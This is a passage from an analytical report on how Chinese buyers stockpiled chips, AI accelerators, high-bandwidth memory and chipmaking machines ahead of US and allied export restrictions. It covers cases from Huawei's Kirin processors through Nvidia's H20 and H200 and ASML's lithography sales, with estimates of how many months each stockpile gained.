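The sellers' attitude may explain much of the difference between Russia and the chip industry. Many Western companies wanted to leave Russia in 2022, whereas American chipmakers have generally wanted to keep their Chinese customers. So neither Allen's 43 per cent rise nor the 34 per cent fall in Russia is a good forecast for chips. The history of a single buyer, Huawei, is more useful evidence.

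### Huawei's phone chips, 2019 to 2023

In late 2018, only Apple and Huawei sold phones with 7-nanometre processors. Huawei's subsidiary HiSilicon, which also designs its Ascend AI chips, designed the Kirin processors in Huawei's phones, and the Taiwanese company TSMC made them. Huawei was once TSMC's second-largest customer, after Apple, according to PhoneArena's *Huawei is reportedly all out of its homegrown chips*.

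The United States added Huawei to the Entity List in May 2019. TSMC continued to make Kirin processors after the listing, and HiSilicon began designing replacements for some of the American chips Huawei had been buying. Huawei (2020) reported that its revenue rose 19.1 per cent in 2019, to 858.8 billion yuan. Revenue from its consumer business, which includes phones, rose 34 per cent, according to Converge Digest (2020).

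Even so, Huawei blamed American restrictions for $12 billion in lost revenue in 2019 (Barrett, 2020, *Huawei blames U.S. ban for $12 billion in lost revenue last year*). Google had withdrawn its apps and services from new Huawei phones in May 2019, which made them much less attractive outside China. Huawei's revenue grew 36.2 per cent in China that year but fell 13.9 per cent in the rest of the Asia-Pacific region. This part of the restrictions worked almost immediately because a phone maker cannot stockpile online services as it can processors.

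In May 2020 the Commerce Department concluded that the listing had not achieved its goals and extended the foreign direct product rule to chips that HiSilicon designed and foreign factories made with American technology. Factories had 120 days, until mid-September, to deliver chips already in production, and Huawei rushed orders through TSMC. Until August 2020 the new rule did not cover chips designed by other companies, and CSIS says this allowed Huawei "to engage in a massive stockpiling effort".

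Huawei therefore had about 16 months between the first serious warning and TSMC's last deliveries. Its cash flow fell 61.5 per cent in 2020, to $5.4 billion, although revenue rose 3.8 per cent. Barrett (2021), in *Huawei's plan to stockpile chips didn't pay off*, attributed the fall to the rush to stockpile chips.

The next year's accounts show the reverse. In its 2021 annual report, Huawei said that cash flow from operations had risen 69.4 per cent, even though revenue had fallen to 636.8 billion yuan. A company using up parts it had already paid for would show this pattern. Cost-cutting also helped, including a 9.3 billion yuan cut in selling and administrative expenses.

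Sales fell long before the stockpile ran out. Huawei's revenue fell 11 per cent in the last quarter of 2020 and 28.5 per cent in 2021. HiSilicon's revenue fell 82 per cent in 2021, from $8.2 billion to $1.5 billion, according to figures from the research firm Gartner in the South China Morning Post's *China’s semiconductor ambitions take a hit*. Part of the fall in Huawei's revenue came from the sale of Honor, its cheaper phone brand, in late 2020. But Huawei sold Honor partly because of the chip shortage, since the sale let it save its chips for network equipment and expensive phones.

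Rationing made the stockpile last much longer than outsiders expected. In March 2021 Neil Shah of Counterpoint Research, a firm that tracks the phone market, estimated that the chips would run out by the middle of that year. Counterpoint's later figures, reported in Tech Wire Asia's *Huawei has ran out of chips for smartphones*, show a slower decline:

| Quarter | HiSilicon's share of the world market for phone processors |
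|---|---|
| Second quarter of 2020 | 16% |
| Second quarter of 2021 | 3% |
| Second quarter of 2022 | 0.4% |
| Third quarter of 2022 | 0% |

Counterpoint concluded that Huawei had "finished its inventory of HiSilicon chipsets". Huawei's stock of phone processors therefore lasted about two years after the last TSMC deliveries, compared with the roughly nine months implied by Shah's estimate. Chips for Huawei's other products may have lasted longer.

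Huawei also received permission to buy Qualcomm processors without 5G, the fastest type of mobile connection, and used them in its main phones of 2021 and 2022. Between November 2020 and April 2021, American officials approved 113 licences worth $61 billion for Huawei's suppliers, according to a Reuters analysis cited by CSIS. Not every licensed sale necessarily took place, so actual deliveries may have been much smaller.

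On 29 August 2023 Huawei launched the Mate 60 Pro with a 5G processor that HiSilicon designed and SMIC made in China. SMIC had been working on the manufacturing process since at least early 2020, before TSMC stopped deliveries to Huawei. Huawei's stockpile covered about two of the three years between the last deliveries and the new phone.

| Stage | Dates | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Entity List to the rule on HiSilicon's chips | May 2019 to May 2020 | 12 months |
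| Last deliveries from TSMC | May to September 2020 | 120 days |
| Last deliveries to the first fall in quarterly revenue | September to the last quarter of 2020 | Less than 4 months |
| Last deliveries to the end of the phone-processor stockpile | September 2020 to the third quarter of 2022 | About 2 years |
| End of the stockpile to a Chinese-made replacement | Third quarter of 2022 to August 2023 | About 1 year |

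The new processor did not restore Huawei's sales to their 2019 level of 240 million phones. After the launch, the company expected to sell about 40 million in 2023, roughly half of them with the new processor, and industry analysts said it was aiming for 60 million in 2024.

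## AI chips and memory bought before the cut-off dates

Huawei had about 16 months to stock up on phone processors. Buyers of AI chips have usually had much less time. Many of the chips they ordered never arrived, so order sizes are a poor guide to how much they stockpiled.

### The A800 and H800 orders of 2023

Nvidia slowed the A800's links to 400 gigabytes per second and the H800's to 300 to stay under the 2022 limit of 600, according to CSIS. Chinese companies rushed to order both chips.

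By August 2023 Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered $1 billion worth of Nvidia A800s, about 100,000 chips, for delivery that year, and another $4 billion worth of Nvidia processors for delivery in 2024. The Financial Times obtained these figures from people familiar with the orders (Malay Mail, 2023). They imply a price of about $10,000 per A800.

In October, the Wall Street Journal reported that major Chinese companies had ordered more than $5 billion worth of chips for 2024 alone. This figure is different from the $5 billion total above. World Trade Scanner's *Nvidia’s $5 Billion of China Orders in Limbo After Latest U.S. Curbs* reprints the article.

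US officials announced their new rule on 17 October 2023, to take effect a month later. Nvidia had already delivered its Chinese orders for 2023 and planned to use the month to rush out some of the 2024 orders. But on 23 October officials told it to stop the exports immediately, according to TechNode (2023). Lim (2023) reported in *Nvidia wobbles on fear U.S. export rules could force it to cancel* that Nvidia disclosed the instruction the next day in a filing that listed the A100, A800, H100, H800 and L40S.

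Buyers thus lost 25 days of deliveries, or about $340 million at an even pace of $5 billion a year. Nvidia could have shipped more by hurrying, but it had not prioritized making A800s and H800s in 2023 and probably had few to spare. It began looking for customers elsewhere, and buyers never stockpiled most of the 2024 orders.

The four tests for stockpiling give mixed results for the chips that did arrive. Planned spending rose from $1 billion in 2023 to at least $4 billion in 2024, which looks like a rush to stockpile, but companies everywhere were buying chips to build language models after ChatGPT's success. Epoch AI estimates that worldwide sales of AI chips, measured in computing power, grew about sixfold in 2023 and about 2.5-fold a year after that. Nvidia's explanation, reported in Yicai's *Web Giants Spend Big Each Year, Nvidia Says*, was that internet companies often order data-centre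 equipment many months in advance.

The timing is more suggestive of stockpiling. JW Insights, relaying the Financial Times report, linked the buying to fears of new American controls. In the weeks before the October rule, some Chinese companies also discussed buying more L40S chips because the industry expected officials to ban the A800 and H800. The rule did ban those two chips, but it also covered the L40S, and sales then fell only because they had become illegal.

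Buyers could fall back on Nvidia's V100, a weaker chip from 2017. Analysts at Bernstein Research estimated that training AI systems on it would cost 30 per cent more. If buyers could get enough V100s, they had less reason to stockpile.

### What Tencent and Baidu told investors

The most direct evidence of stockpiling in 2023 comes from the buyers. In November, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told analysts that the company had "one of the largest inventories of AI chips in China" because it had been the first to order H800s. BNN Bloomberg reported that the chips would be enough to develop at least a couple more generations of Hunyuan, Tencent's AI model.

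Lau was less confident about Tencent's cloud business, which rents computing power to other companies. According to BusinessLIVE's *Tencent has Nvidia AI chip stockpile but is now looking local* (2023), Lau expected the restrictions to affect the cloud business eventually and said Tencent would have to use its chips more efficiently and look for Chinese alternatives.

A week later, Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, similarly said that the company had enough chips to keep improving its Ernie model for one or two years (Fan, 2023, *US chip export rules to have limited impact on Baidu*). Li added that a finished model can run on less powerful chips than those needed to train it. Baidu was also looking for other suppliers and had reportedly ordered chips from Huawei, according to the South China Morning Post's *Baidu forecasts AI revenue growth and limited short-term impact*.

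Lau had an obvious reason to reassure investors, but the forecast held up well. Two years later, in November 2025, Lau said that a shortage of AI chips was slowing Tencent's cloud growth, Mo and Goh (2025) reported in *China's Tencent says chip shortage curbs cloud growth despite strong Q3 results*. Tencent was giving its own projects priority over outside customers. It still had enough chips for internal use, according to Sun's *Tencent Says It Has Sufficient GPUs for HunYuan Model*.

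Tencent's capital expenditure also fell, to 13 billion yuan in the third quarter of 2025, 24 per cent less than a year earlier, according to Deep News' *TENCENT Expects 2025 Capex Below Guidance, Sufficient GPU Reserves* (2025). Lau's remarks about the cloud business make a chip shortage the more likely reason, though a company with plenty of chips might also cut spending.

Chinese companies could legally buy another Nvidia chip, the H20, for part of those two years, so the effect of the H800 stockpile is hard to isolate. Baidu's forecast is even harder to check because Li counted on alternatives as well as stored chips.

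Lau and Li were also estimating how long their existing chips would remain good enough for their main model, rather than coverage time. A phone maker uses up a processor with every phone it sells, but an AI developer can train one model after another on the same chips. Those chips usually remain good enough for much longer than the company can keep adding more as planned.

### The H20 from design to write-down

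Nvidia designed the H20 to avoid the licence requirement in the October 2023 rule. Under that rule, a chip with a TPP between 1,600 and 2,400 needed a licence only if its performance density was at least 3.2. The H20 has a TPP of about 2,370 and, because the chip is large, a density of about 2.9. The industry analyst Richard Windsor estimated that the H20 could do 14 per cent as much computing as Nvidia's high-end chip, according to Mobile World Live. But the rule did not limit memory speed, and the H20 has faster memory than the H100, so it is useful for running trained models.

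Gina Raimondo, then the US commerce secretary, had criticised such redesigns and said that if Nvidia made another she would control it "the very next day". But the H20 remained legal until April 2025.

Nvidia normally reports revenue by region and type of business rather than by chip, so H20 sales in 2024 are uncertain. The new licence requirement led it to publish figures for early 2025. Nvidia (2025) reported H20 sales of $4.6 billion in the quarter that ended on 27 April, all from before the requirement. It could not ship another $2.5 billion worth, according to the company statement quoted by TipRanks. Without the requirement, H20 sales for the quarter would have been about $7.1 billion.

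Nvidia sold $4.6 billion worth of the chips in the first 72 days of the quarter, about $64 million a day. To ship the other $2.5 billion in the remaining 19 days, it would have needed to deliver about $132 million a day, twice the earlier rate. The planned increase could mean that buyers were hurrying to beat a ban, but suppliers often ship more at the end of a quarter, and demand was rising anyway after DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025.

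US officials told Nvidia on 9 April that the H20 needed a licence and on 14 April that the requirement would last indefinitely, according to Fidelity's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*. The officials worried that buyers might use the chips in a Chinese supercomputer. Because they imposed the requirement by letter, buyers had no official notice period.

As a result, Nvidia was left with much of the unsold stock. It expected to write off $5.5 billion for H20s it held and for supplies it had promised to buy. The final charge was $4.5 billion, which cut its adjusted gross margin for the quarter from 71.3 to 61 per cent. Windsor thought that Nvidia would struggle to sell such a weak chip in other countries. In the next quarter, Nvidia reversed only $180 million of the charge, according to Nvidia (2026).

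In July 2025 the US government reversed course and agreed to license H20 sales. Low sales after such a change would normally be good evidence of earlier stockpiling. H20 sales were only about $50 million in the quarter to October 2025, according to VectorShift's summary of Nvidia's earnings call. That was less than 0.1 per cent of the company's revenue of $57 billion (Nvidia, 2025).

But the Chinese government was by then discouraging purchases. In September 2025 China's internet regulator told companies including ByteDance and Alibaba to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Tells Tech Cos to Stop Buying Nvidia AI Chips* (2025). Nvidia blamed the missing H20 orders on geopolitical problems and stronger Chinese competition. Stockpiles may also have contributed, but the sales figures do not show how much each cause mattered.

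### The H200 and the chips held in Hong Kong

President Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the much more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers. The first deliveries came about eight months later.

The United States caused part of the delay. BIS changed its licensing policy in January 2026, and by May the United States had approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), the chips also had to go from the factory in Taiwan to the United States, where they incurred a 25 per cent tariff, before they could go to China.

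Beijing then became the main obstacle. In July, Chinese officials reportedly told companies that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training models, but should use Chinese chips to run them. Total approvals might cover fewer than 200,000 chips. When the first deliveries arrived in August, each company's American licence reportedly allowed up to 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside mainland China, according to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*.

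By early November about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports, two people familiar with the matter told Reuters. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), which carried the Reuters report, also described signs of scarcity on the mainland, where sellers were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier.

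On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed H200-generation chips to China in the quarter to 25 October. Nvidia had since stopped shipping them, but Kress did not say why or whether the halt was permanent. Betz (2026) reported in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* that Nvidia had left Chinese data-centre revenue out of its next forecast.

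The two reports are hard to reconcile if they describe the same chips. Sales of $2.4 billion for 600,000 chips would be $4,000 per chip, far too little for an H200. At an assumed price of $30,000, the quarter's sales would be about 80,000 chips, and the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong would be worth $18 billion. Unless the estimate of 600,000 is wrong, most of the chips in Hong Kong must have been outside that quarter's sales. Nvidia or a distributor may still own them, or buyers may have paid for them in another quarter.

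The mainland price suggests that buyers wanted to use the chips in Hong Kong immediately, not stockpile them. If so, the Chinese government created this stock by delaying imports, and mainland developers get no computing power from it until officials let the chips in. Inventory figures alone would not distinguish such a stock from a deliberate stockpile.

The latest large order is for a weaker chip that Nvidia can sell without a licence. BNN Bloomberg's *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026) reported that the three companies have ordered more than three million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, worth over $35 billion at list price. Stan (2026) reported in *Nvidia blames “outdated” curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s* that Nvidia may fill only 5 to 10 per cent of these orders. That would be roughly 150,000 to 300,000 cards, worth $1.75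 billion to $3.5 billion.

Orders this large may partly reflect the shortage, because a buyer who expects to receive a tenth of an order has a reason to order ten times what it wants. The orders for three million cards therefore show that demand exceeds supply, but not how many cards the companies need or plan to store.

### Memory and processor dies for Huawei's Ascend chips

A company can also stockpile parts and assemble the chips later. The two main parts of Huawei's Ascend AI chips are processor dies (the pieces of silicon that do the calculations) and stacks of high-bandwidth memory.

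TSMC stopped making chips for Huawei in September 2020, but dies it later made for another company ended up in Huawei's Ascend chips. CSIS reported in 2025 that there were more than two million of these dies.

High-bandwidth memory could be bought legally for longer than AI processors. The December 2024 rule restricting it gave buyers 29 days to take final deliveries. Even a buyer with plenty of processor dies cannot build an AI chip without this memory. CSIS considers memory a better target for restrictions than processors, partly because so few companies can make it.

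The Ascend 910C, for example, combines two processor dies with eight memory stacks. The number of complete chips that a stock can yield is therefore the smaller of two numbers:

complete chips = the smaller of (dies ÷ 2) and (memory stacks ÷ 8)

The table applies this formula to several assumed stocks.

| Processor dies | Memory stacks | Chips the dies allow | Chips the memory allows | Complete chips |
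|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 4 million | 1 million | 500,000 | 500,000 |
| 2 million | 8 million | 1 million | 1 million | 1 million |
| 2 million | 12 million | 1 million | 1.5 million | 1 million |
| 3 million | 12 million | 1.5 million | 1.5 million | 1.5 million |

A stockpile of two million dies and four million memory stacks would yield no more chips with another million dies, but 100,000 more with another 800,000 memory stacks. Faulty assembly reduces output further. If a quarter of the finished chips do not work, two million dies and eight million stacks yield 750,000 usable chips, and the good parts inside the faulty ones may be lost.

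Huawei does not publish the size of its memory stock, but CSIS's projection of 1.9 million Ascend chips for the end of 2025 gives a rough idea of how much it has used. Earlier models such as the 910B have four memory stacks and the 910C has eight, so the chips would contain 7.6 million stacks if they were all 910Bs and 15.2 million if they were all 910Cs. Chinese makers could not yet produce the necessary memory, so if the projection was about right, Huawei must have imported millions of stacks, probably most of them before the end of 2024.

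That does not prove Huawei was stockpiling, because it may have put much of the memory into chips straight away. Trade data are little help because customs categories usually combine high-bandwidth memory with other types. The strongest sign of stockpiling is that Ascend production continued after the ban, although some memory may have arrived through intermediaries after it took effect.

How long a memory stock lasts depends on how quickly Huawei builds chips. If Huawei had eight million stacks at the start of 2025 and made 50,000 Ascend 910Cs a month, it would use 400,000 stacks a month and run out at the end of August 2026. At 100,000 chips a month, it would run out at the end of October 2025. Huawei announced in September 2025 that Ascend chips due in 2026 would use high-bandwidth memory of its own design, so it was evidently preparing to do without imports.

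The ban on memory covered memory sold separately, but not the memory already attached to each H20. Chinese companies could therefore keep importing fast memory inside Nvidia's chips until April 2025, though Huawei could not easily use it in that form.

### How many months the purchases gained

Estimates of the time gained range from about two months to two years. They differ so widely mainly because they measure different things.

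| Purchase or stock | Basis of the estimate | Time gained |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 A800s for delivery in 2023 | $1 billion, compared with planned purchases of $4–5 billion in 2024 | 2.4 to 3 months |
| Baidu's chips in November 2023 | Li's statement about improving Ernie | 1 to 2 years |
| H20s sold from January to April 2025 | $4.6 billion, compared with planned sales of $7.1 billion a quarter | Up to 2 months |
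| Tencent's chips after the H20 letter | Time until Lau reported a shortage in November 2025 | At most 7 months |
| Eight million memory stacks | Assumed output of 50,000 to 100,000 Ascend 910Cs a month | 10 to 20 months |

The estimates for the A800 and H20 assume that buyers stored every chip. They almost certainly used many immediately, which would make the real figures lower. But the A800 estimate leaves out H800s, which made up much of Tencent's stock, and the H20 estimate leaves out any chips buyers had saved from 2024.

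Tencent's experience is the best check on these calculations because it reflects all the chips the company owned. Seven months after the H20 letter, Tencent had too few chips for its cloud customers but enough for its own models. It may have run short earlier, so seven months is an upper limit on how long its stock met all its needs. The stock lasted longer for Tencent's Hunyuan models because the company gave its own work priority.

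A stockpile also only has to last until companies can legally buy more chips. Chinese companies lost access to the A800 and H800 in October 2023 but could buy the H20 the following year, so a few months of stored chips covered much of the gap. The wait after April 2025 was far longer, because H20 sales barely resumed and the first H200s did not arrive until August 2026, 16 months later.

The chips in Hong Kong could postpone the next shortage if Beijing let them into mainland China. A rough estimate puts Nvidia's licensed sales at 80,000 chips a quarter. At that rate, 600,000 H200s would last 22 months, or about 13 months if demand grew 2.5-fold a year. Companies would probably install them much faster, because import limits have kept them from buying nearly as many as they want.

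## Chipmaking machines bought before the cut-off dates

Buyers of chipmaking machines had several months' warning of restrictions in 2023, whereas buyers of AI chips usually had a few weeks' warning of a ban, or none. The machine buyers had longer because the United States wanted Japan and the Netherlands to restrict the same kinds of machines, and both governments first had to write their own rules.

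### How allied agreement added delay

American toolmakers lost many sales to advanced Chinese factories in October 2022, but their Japanese and Dutch competitors could still supply those factories. The US government therefore negotiated with both countries to keep their companies from becoming an alternative source, according to CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*.

On 28 January 2023, ASML announced that governments had taken steps towards an agreement, but warned that turning it into legislation "will take time" (ASML, 2023). The table shows how long it took.

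| Step | Japan | Netherlands |
|---|---|---|
| Government announces its plan | 31 March 2023 | 8 March 2023 |
| Rule takes effect | 23 July 2023 | 1 September 2023 |
| Time between the two | 114 days | 177 days |
| Time since the American rule of 7 October 2022 | 289 days | 329 days |

Neither rule was a complete ban. Japan's covers 23 types of equipment, mostly for depositing, etching and cleaning thin layers. Exporters need an individual licence to sell this equipment to about 160 countries, including China, but the government may approve a sale if it sees no risk of military use.

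The Dutch rule covers ASML's most advanced immersion machines, the NXT:2000i and later models, which shine deep-ultraviolet light through a film of water to print finer patterns. On the day the rule took effect, ASML said it already had licences to keep shipping these machines to China until the end of the year, according to Global Times' *ASML obtains licenses to continue chip tool export to China* (2023). Most buyers could therefore take deliveries for almost 15 months after the American rule.

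A few buyers lost their machines shortly before the deadline. ASML's *Statement regarding partial revocation export license* (2024) disclosed that the Dutch government had partly revoked an export licence for two models, the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i, which affected a small number of Chinese customers. These machines cost €80 million to €90 million each. Dutch News' *ASML says Dutch government partly withdrew export licence* (2024) cited a Bloomberg report that the United States had pressed for the decision.

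The Dutch rule did not cover two older immersion models, the NXT:1970i and 1980i. The United States began restricting some sales of such machines in October 2023, but the restrictions applied only to sales to a limited number of advanced factories. The Dutch government took over this licensing in September 2024, which ASML called a technical change.

### Customs records from 2022 to 2024

China's imports of chipmaking machines from Japan rose 41.6 per cent from May to June 2023, to $804 million, but June was an average month that followed a weak May. Li (2023), of the consultancy JW Insights, put imports from Japan in the first half of 2023 at $4.83 billion, or $805 million a month. June's imports were also 10.5 per cent lower than a year earlier. The South China Morning Post's *Tech war* nevertheless attributed the rise from May to chipmakers stocking up before the Japanese rule took effect.

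Imports of Dutch machines are stronger evidence of a rush. From January to July 2023, China imported $2.58 billion of Dutch lithography machines, 64.8 per cent more than a year earlier. Shen (2023) reported in *Chinese imports of ASML lithography chip-making machines have surged* that this was already more than ASML had expected to sell to China in the whole year.

In November 2023 China imported 16 Dutch lithography machines for $762.7 million, up 1,050 per cent from a year earlier, according to Evertiq's *China's lithography imports from the Netherlands rise 1050%*. The increase is so large partly because imports in November 2022 were only about $66 million. The 16 machines cost about $48 million each on average, so some must have been models much cheaper than the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i.

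| Period | Chinese imports | Value | Change on a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | Machines from Japan | $804 million | −10.5% |
| June and July 2023 | All chipmaking machines | Nearly $5 billion | +70% |
| July to September 2023 | All chipmaking machines | Not given here | +93% |
| October 2023 | All chipmaking machines | $4.3 billion | Nearly +80% |
| November 2023 | Dutch lithography machines | $762.7 million | +1,050% |
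| January to July 2024 | All chipmaking machines | $25.9 billion | +44% |

The figures for June and July 2023 come from China Economic Review's *China chipmaking equipment imports hit record highs*, those for the third quarter from TechNode's *China's imports of chip making equipment rose by 93% in Q3* (2023), and those for October from Cao's *China sees surge in value of semiconductor manufacturing equipment orders* (2023). China's imports of all goods from the Netherlands also rose 29.5 per cent that month, although its trade with the European Union as a whole was falling.

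These reports do not always count the same machines, so their totals cannot be combined into a single series. Li puts China's equipment imports in 2022 at $34.7 billion. Hsiao's *China imports over 400 lithography machines from the Netherlands* leaves out equipment for making wafers and displays. It gives $27.4 billion for 2023, up 46.5 per cent from the year before, which implies only $18.7 billion for 2022.

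The increases in late 2023 also look large because sales had been weak a year earlier. In the last quarter of 2022, exports of chipmaking machines to China fell 16 per cent from Japan, 44 per cent from the Netherlands and 50 per cent from the United States, according to the Aerospace Corporation's *Chip equipment exports to China tumble as U.S. pushes decoupling*.

The same problem affects the 2024 figure. According to Mobile World Live (2024), imports in the first seven months of the year were $21.6 billion in 2022, $18 billion in 2023 and $25.9 billion in 2024. The 2024 figure was 44 per cent higher than that for 2023 but only 20 per cent higher than that for 2022, an average increase of about 9.5 per cent a year since 2022.

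China's imports from Japan kept rising after Japan's rule took effect in July 2023. In the first quarter of 2024 Japan exported $3.32 billion of chipmaking equipment, parts and display-making equipment to China, 82 per cent more than a year earlier. China took half of Japan's exports of chipmaking equipment that quarter, according to TechNode's *Half of Japan's chip making equipment exports headed to China in Q1* (2024). A rush to beat the July deadline cannot explain purchases made eight months later, though buyers may have feared stricter rules to come.

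### Sales to China in 2025 and 2026

Company accounts include sales to China that American export data omit, because American toolmakers increasingly ship from factories in countries such as Singapore and Malaysia. CSIS calculated that the three largest American toolmakers' sales to China were 1.1 times the value of American exports of chipmaking tools to China in 2016 and 3.1 times in 2024.

The five leading toolmakers (Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA, ASML and Tokyo Electron) sold $38 billion worth of products and services to China in 2024, 66 per cent more than in 2022. These sales made up 39 per cent of their revenue. The figures come from *Selling the Forges of the Future*, a report by the US House Select Committee on the CCP, which wants much stricter controls.

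Sales to China then levelled off. SEAJ (2026), Japan's association of chip-equipment makers, put equipment sales in China at $49.55 billion in 2024 and $49.31 billion in 2025. Worldwide sales grew 15 per cent, so China's share fell from 42 to 37 per cent.

China's share of ASML's sales rose from 24 per cent in the second quarter of 2023 to 46 per cent in the third. It was 49 per cent in the second quarter of 2024 and still 42 per cent in the third quarter of 2025, according to ICT Business' *ASML Expects Significant Sales Drop in China* (2025).

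In October 2025 ASML (2025) predicted that Chinese demand would be "significantly lower" in 2026 than in the previous two years. A year later it expected about 20 per cent of its 2026 sales to come from China (Zhang, 2026, *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*). China's share fell more sharply than ASML's sales there, because its sales elsewhere were growing quickly. The table converts the shares into approximate amounts.

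| Year | ASML's total sales | China's share | Sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | €28.3 billion | 36% | €10.2 billion |
| 2025 | €32.5 billion | About a third | About €10.8 billion |
| 2026 | €44–45 billion | About 20% | About €8.8–9.0 billion |

The 2024 total is calculated backwards from ASML's expected growth of 15 per cent in 2025. The 2025 row uses an October 2025 forecast and China's share up to then. The 2026 forecast comes from *ASML三季度净销售额创单季新高，部分客户就2029至2030年设备采购表达意向* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 金融界. On these figures, sales to China fall by about 18 per cent in 2026.

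### Stockpiles or factories for older chips

CSIS considers stockpiling the most likely explanation for the rise in sales to China. It notes that the US government had said since 2022 that it would update its controls every year, which gave buyers a lasting reason to order early. In July 2024, the heads of the Dutch toolmakers ASML and ASM told investors that Chinese chipmakers would probably buy less soon because they were struggling to "digest" the equipment and spare parts they had already bought. The following month, a Lam Research executive described "inventory stocking" by Chinese customers.

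The rival explanation is that China was building many factories for older chips, such as those in cars and household appliances, and these factories could still legally buy most of the machines they needed. CSIS itself says that Chinese companies turned to older chips after losing access to the best machines, while many foreign companies avoided investing in them because they feared Chinese overproduction. SMIC raised its capital spending by 30 per cent, to $2.3 billion, in the second quarter of 2024. Lim (2023) reported in *Japan's chipmaking companies can't quit the China chip market* that Japanese toolmakers also saw Chinese interest in older equipment.

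Long delivery times are evidence against a last-minute rush of orders. ASML needed about 18 months to fill an order in 2023. Jan-Peter Kleinhans, a researcher at the German think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, therefore calculated that buyers had placed their orders for the machines shipped in late 2023 in the second or third quarter of 2022, according to TechNode's *China's chip making equipment imports from the Netherlands surge tenfold in value* (2023). That was before the American rule of October 2022, but Chinese chipmakers already had reason to worry, because in 2019 the United States had persuaded the Dutch government to cancel a licence for an extreme-ultraviolet machine for SMIC.

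Heise online's *Lithography systems* reports that ASML also says it "underserved" Chinese customers before 2022 and then worked through a backlog of their orders. Its finance chief, Roger Dassen, called the expected fall in 2026 a normalisation, not a sign of stockpiling. ASML has an interest in reassuring investors that its Chinese sales won't collapse, but the long delivery times support its account. It could still have delivered some machines earlier than planned because the Dutch licences were about to expire.

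Purchases fell much later than the stockpiling explanation suggests. The five toolmakers sold China about $15 billion more in 2024 than in 2022. If buyers had brought all of this extra spending forward from 2025, and their needs had stayed at the 2022 level of $23 billion a year, the toolmakers' sales to China would have fallen to about $8 billion in 2025. Instead, total equipment sales in China hardly changed. Growing sales by Chinese toolmakers may have offset some of the fall in imports, but those companies supplied only about 10 to 15 per cent of the Chinese market in 2023.

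Buyers could also have kept their stockpiles and continued to order a year ahead, in which case their purchases would not drop until they felt safe enough to run the stockpiles down. The fall in ASML's sales in 2026 is also inconclusive, because either a shrinking backlog or earlier stockpiling would cause sales to fall.

Even if buyers had stored all $15 billion of the extra machines in 2024, these would have covered only about eight months of purchases at the 2022 rate, or five months at the 2024 rate. They probably stored much less. Chinese demand was still strong in October 2026, when ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said that new factory construction would support it in 2027 and beyond. *阿斯麦CFO：2026年中国大陆市场销售额占比预计维持在20%左右* (2026), from the Chinese news site 钛媒体, reports that Dassen said in July that the extra Chinese demand that year came mainly from processors and similar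 chips for the domestic market.

### Which machines China bought more of

If buyers were stocking up, imports of the restricted machines should have grown most. Hayakawa, Kimura and Yamanouchi tested the effect of the Japanese rule in *The Trade Effects of Export Control Regulations in Japan*, using monthly customs data up to December 2023. They compared Japan's exports of chipmaking machines to China with its exports to countries facing looser rules, and with its exports of similar products that the rule did not cover.

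Exports to China were an estimated 21 to 27 per cent higher than otherwise expected between the rule's announcement and its start, and 70 to 78 per cent higher after it took effect. Stockpiling before a deadline should produce a larger increase before the rule takes effect than after.

Chinese import data divide the machines into ten types. The table lists the types with the clearest changes and gives the range across the study's three versions of the analysis.

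| Type of machine | Country | Period | Imports compared with the expected level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-and-repeat lithography | Japan | After the rule | 4.7 to 7.9 times |
| Other projection lithography | Japan | Between announcement and rule | 2.2 to 2.4 times |
| Physical vapour deposition | Japan | After the rule | 65% to 70% lower |
| Other projection lithography | Netherlands | After the rule | 6.2 to 9.6 times |

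Hayakawa and colleagues suggest that the rise in Japanese step-and-repeat machines came from older models that the restrictions did not cover and that can make power chips for electric cars. This supports the older-chips explanation. The fall in equipment for physical vapour deposition, which coats a wafer with a thin film, suggests that the Japanese rule did reduce some sales.

The rise in shipments of Dutch projection machines is consistent with a rush to deliver before the licences ran out at the end of 2023. But the category includes both restricted and unrestricted models, and the data do not show how much each contributed to the rise.

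An older immersion machine can make ordinary chips, but with multi-patterning it can also help make advanced ones. A Chinese company that bought one for a new factory could therefore also gain some protection against a later ban. The House committee found that ASML sold most of its immersion machines to China in 2024, after the ban on the newest models.

The Dutch lithography machines delivered in late 2023 are the clearest case of buying ahead of a deadline. New factories explain the continued high sales of chipmaking machines overall better than a single rush to buy does.

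The number of machines still in storage is also unclear. CSIS inferred from the toolmakers' remarks in 2024 that many were probably waiting to be installed, but it had no count. High sales since then suggest that factories have installed many of them, because a company with many unused machines has less reason to order more.

### Why machines run on a different clock

A ban on machines leaves a country's existing factories running. If those factories can make 100,000 AI chips a year, they can produce another 500,000 in the five years after the ban.

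Chipmaking machines can last for decades, but they need far more upkeep than chips. Parts wear out, software needs updates, and engineers have to adjust the machines to keep them printing or etching accurately. In the third quarter of 2026, ASML earned €3.3 billion, or 28 per cent of its revenue, from servicing and upgrading machines it had already sold.

Toolmakers also help customers plan factories, install machines and fix production problems. Industry sources told CSIS that before October 2022 this help sometimes included contract research on advanced manufacturing processes for Chinese clients. The US rule issued that month restricted such help for advanced Chinese factories, but as of November 2024 toolmakers could still legally support factories making older chips.

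A stored machine is less useful to its owner than a stored chip, because the owner can put the chip into a server without Nvidia's help but may need the toolmaker's engineers to get a lithography machine working. A ban on servicing would make some stored machines hard to use.

### How a ban on servicing would shorten a stockpile's life

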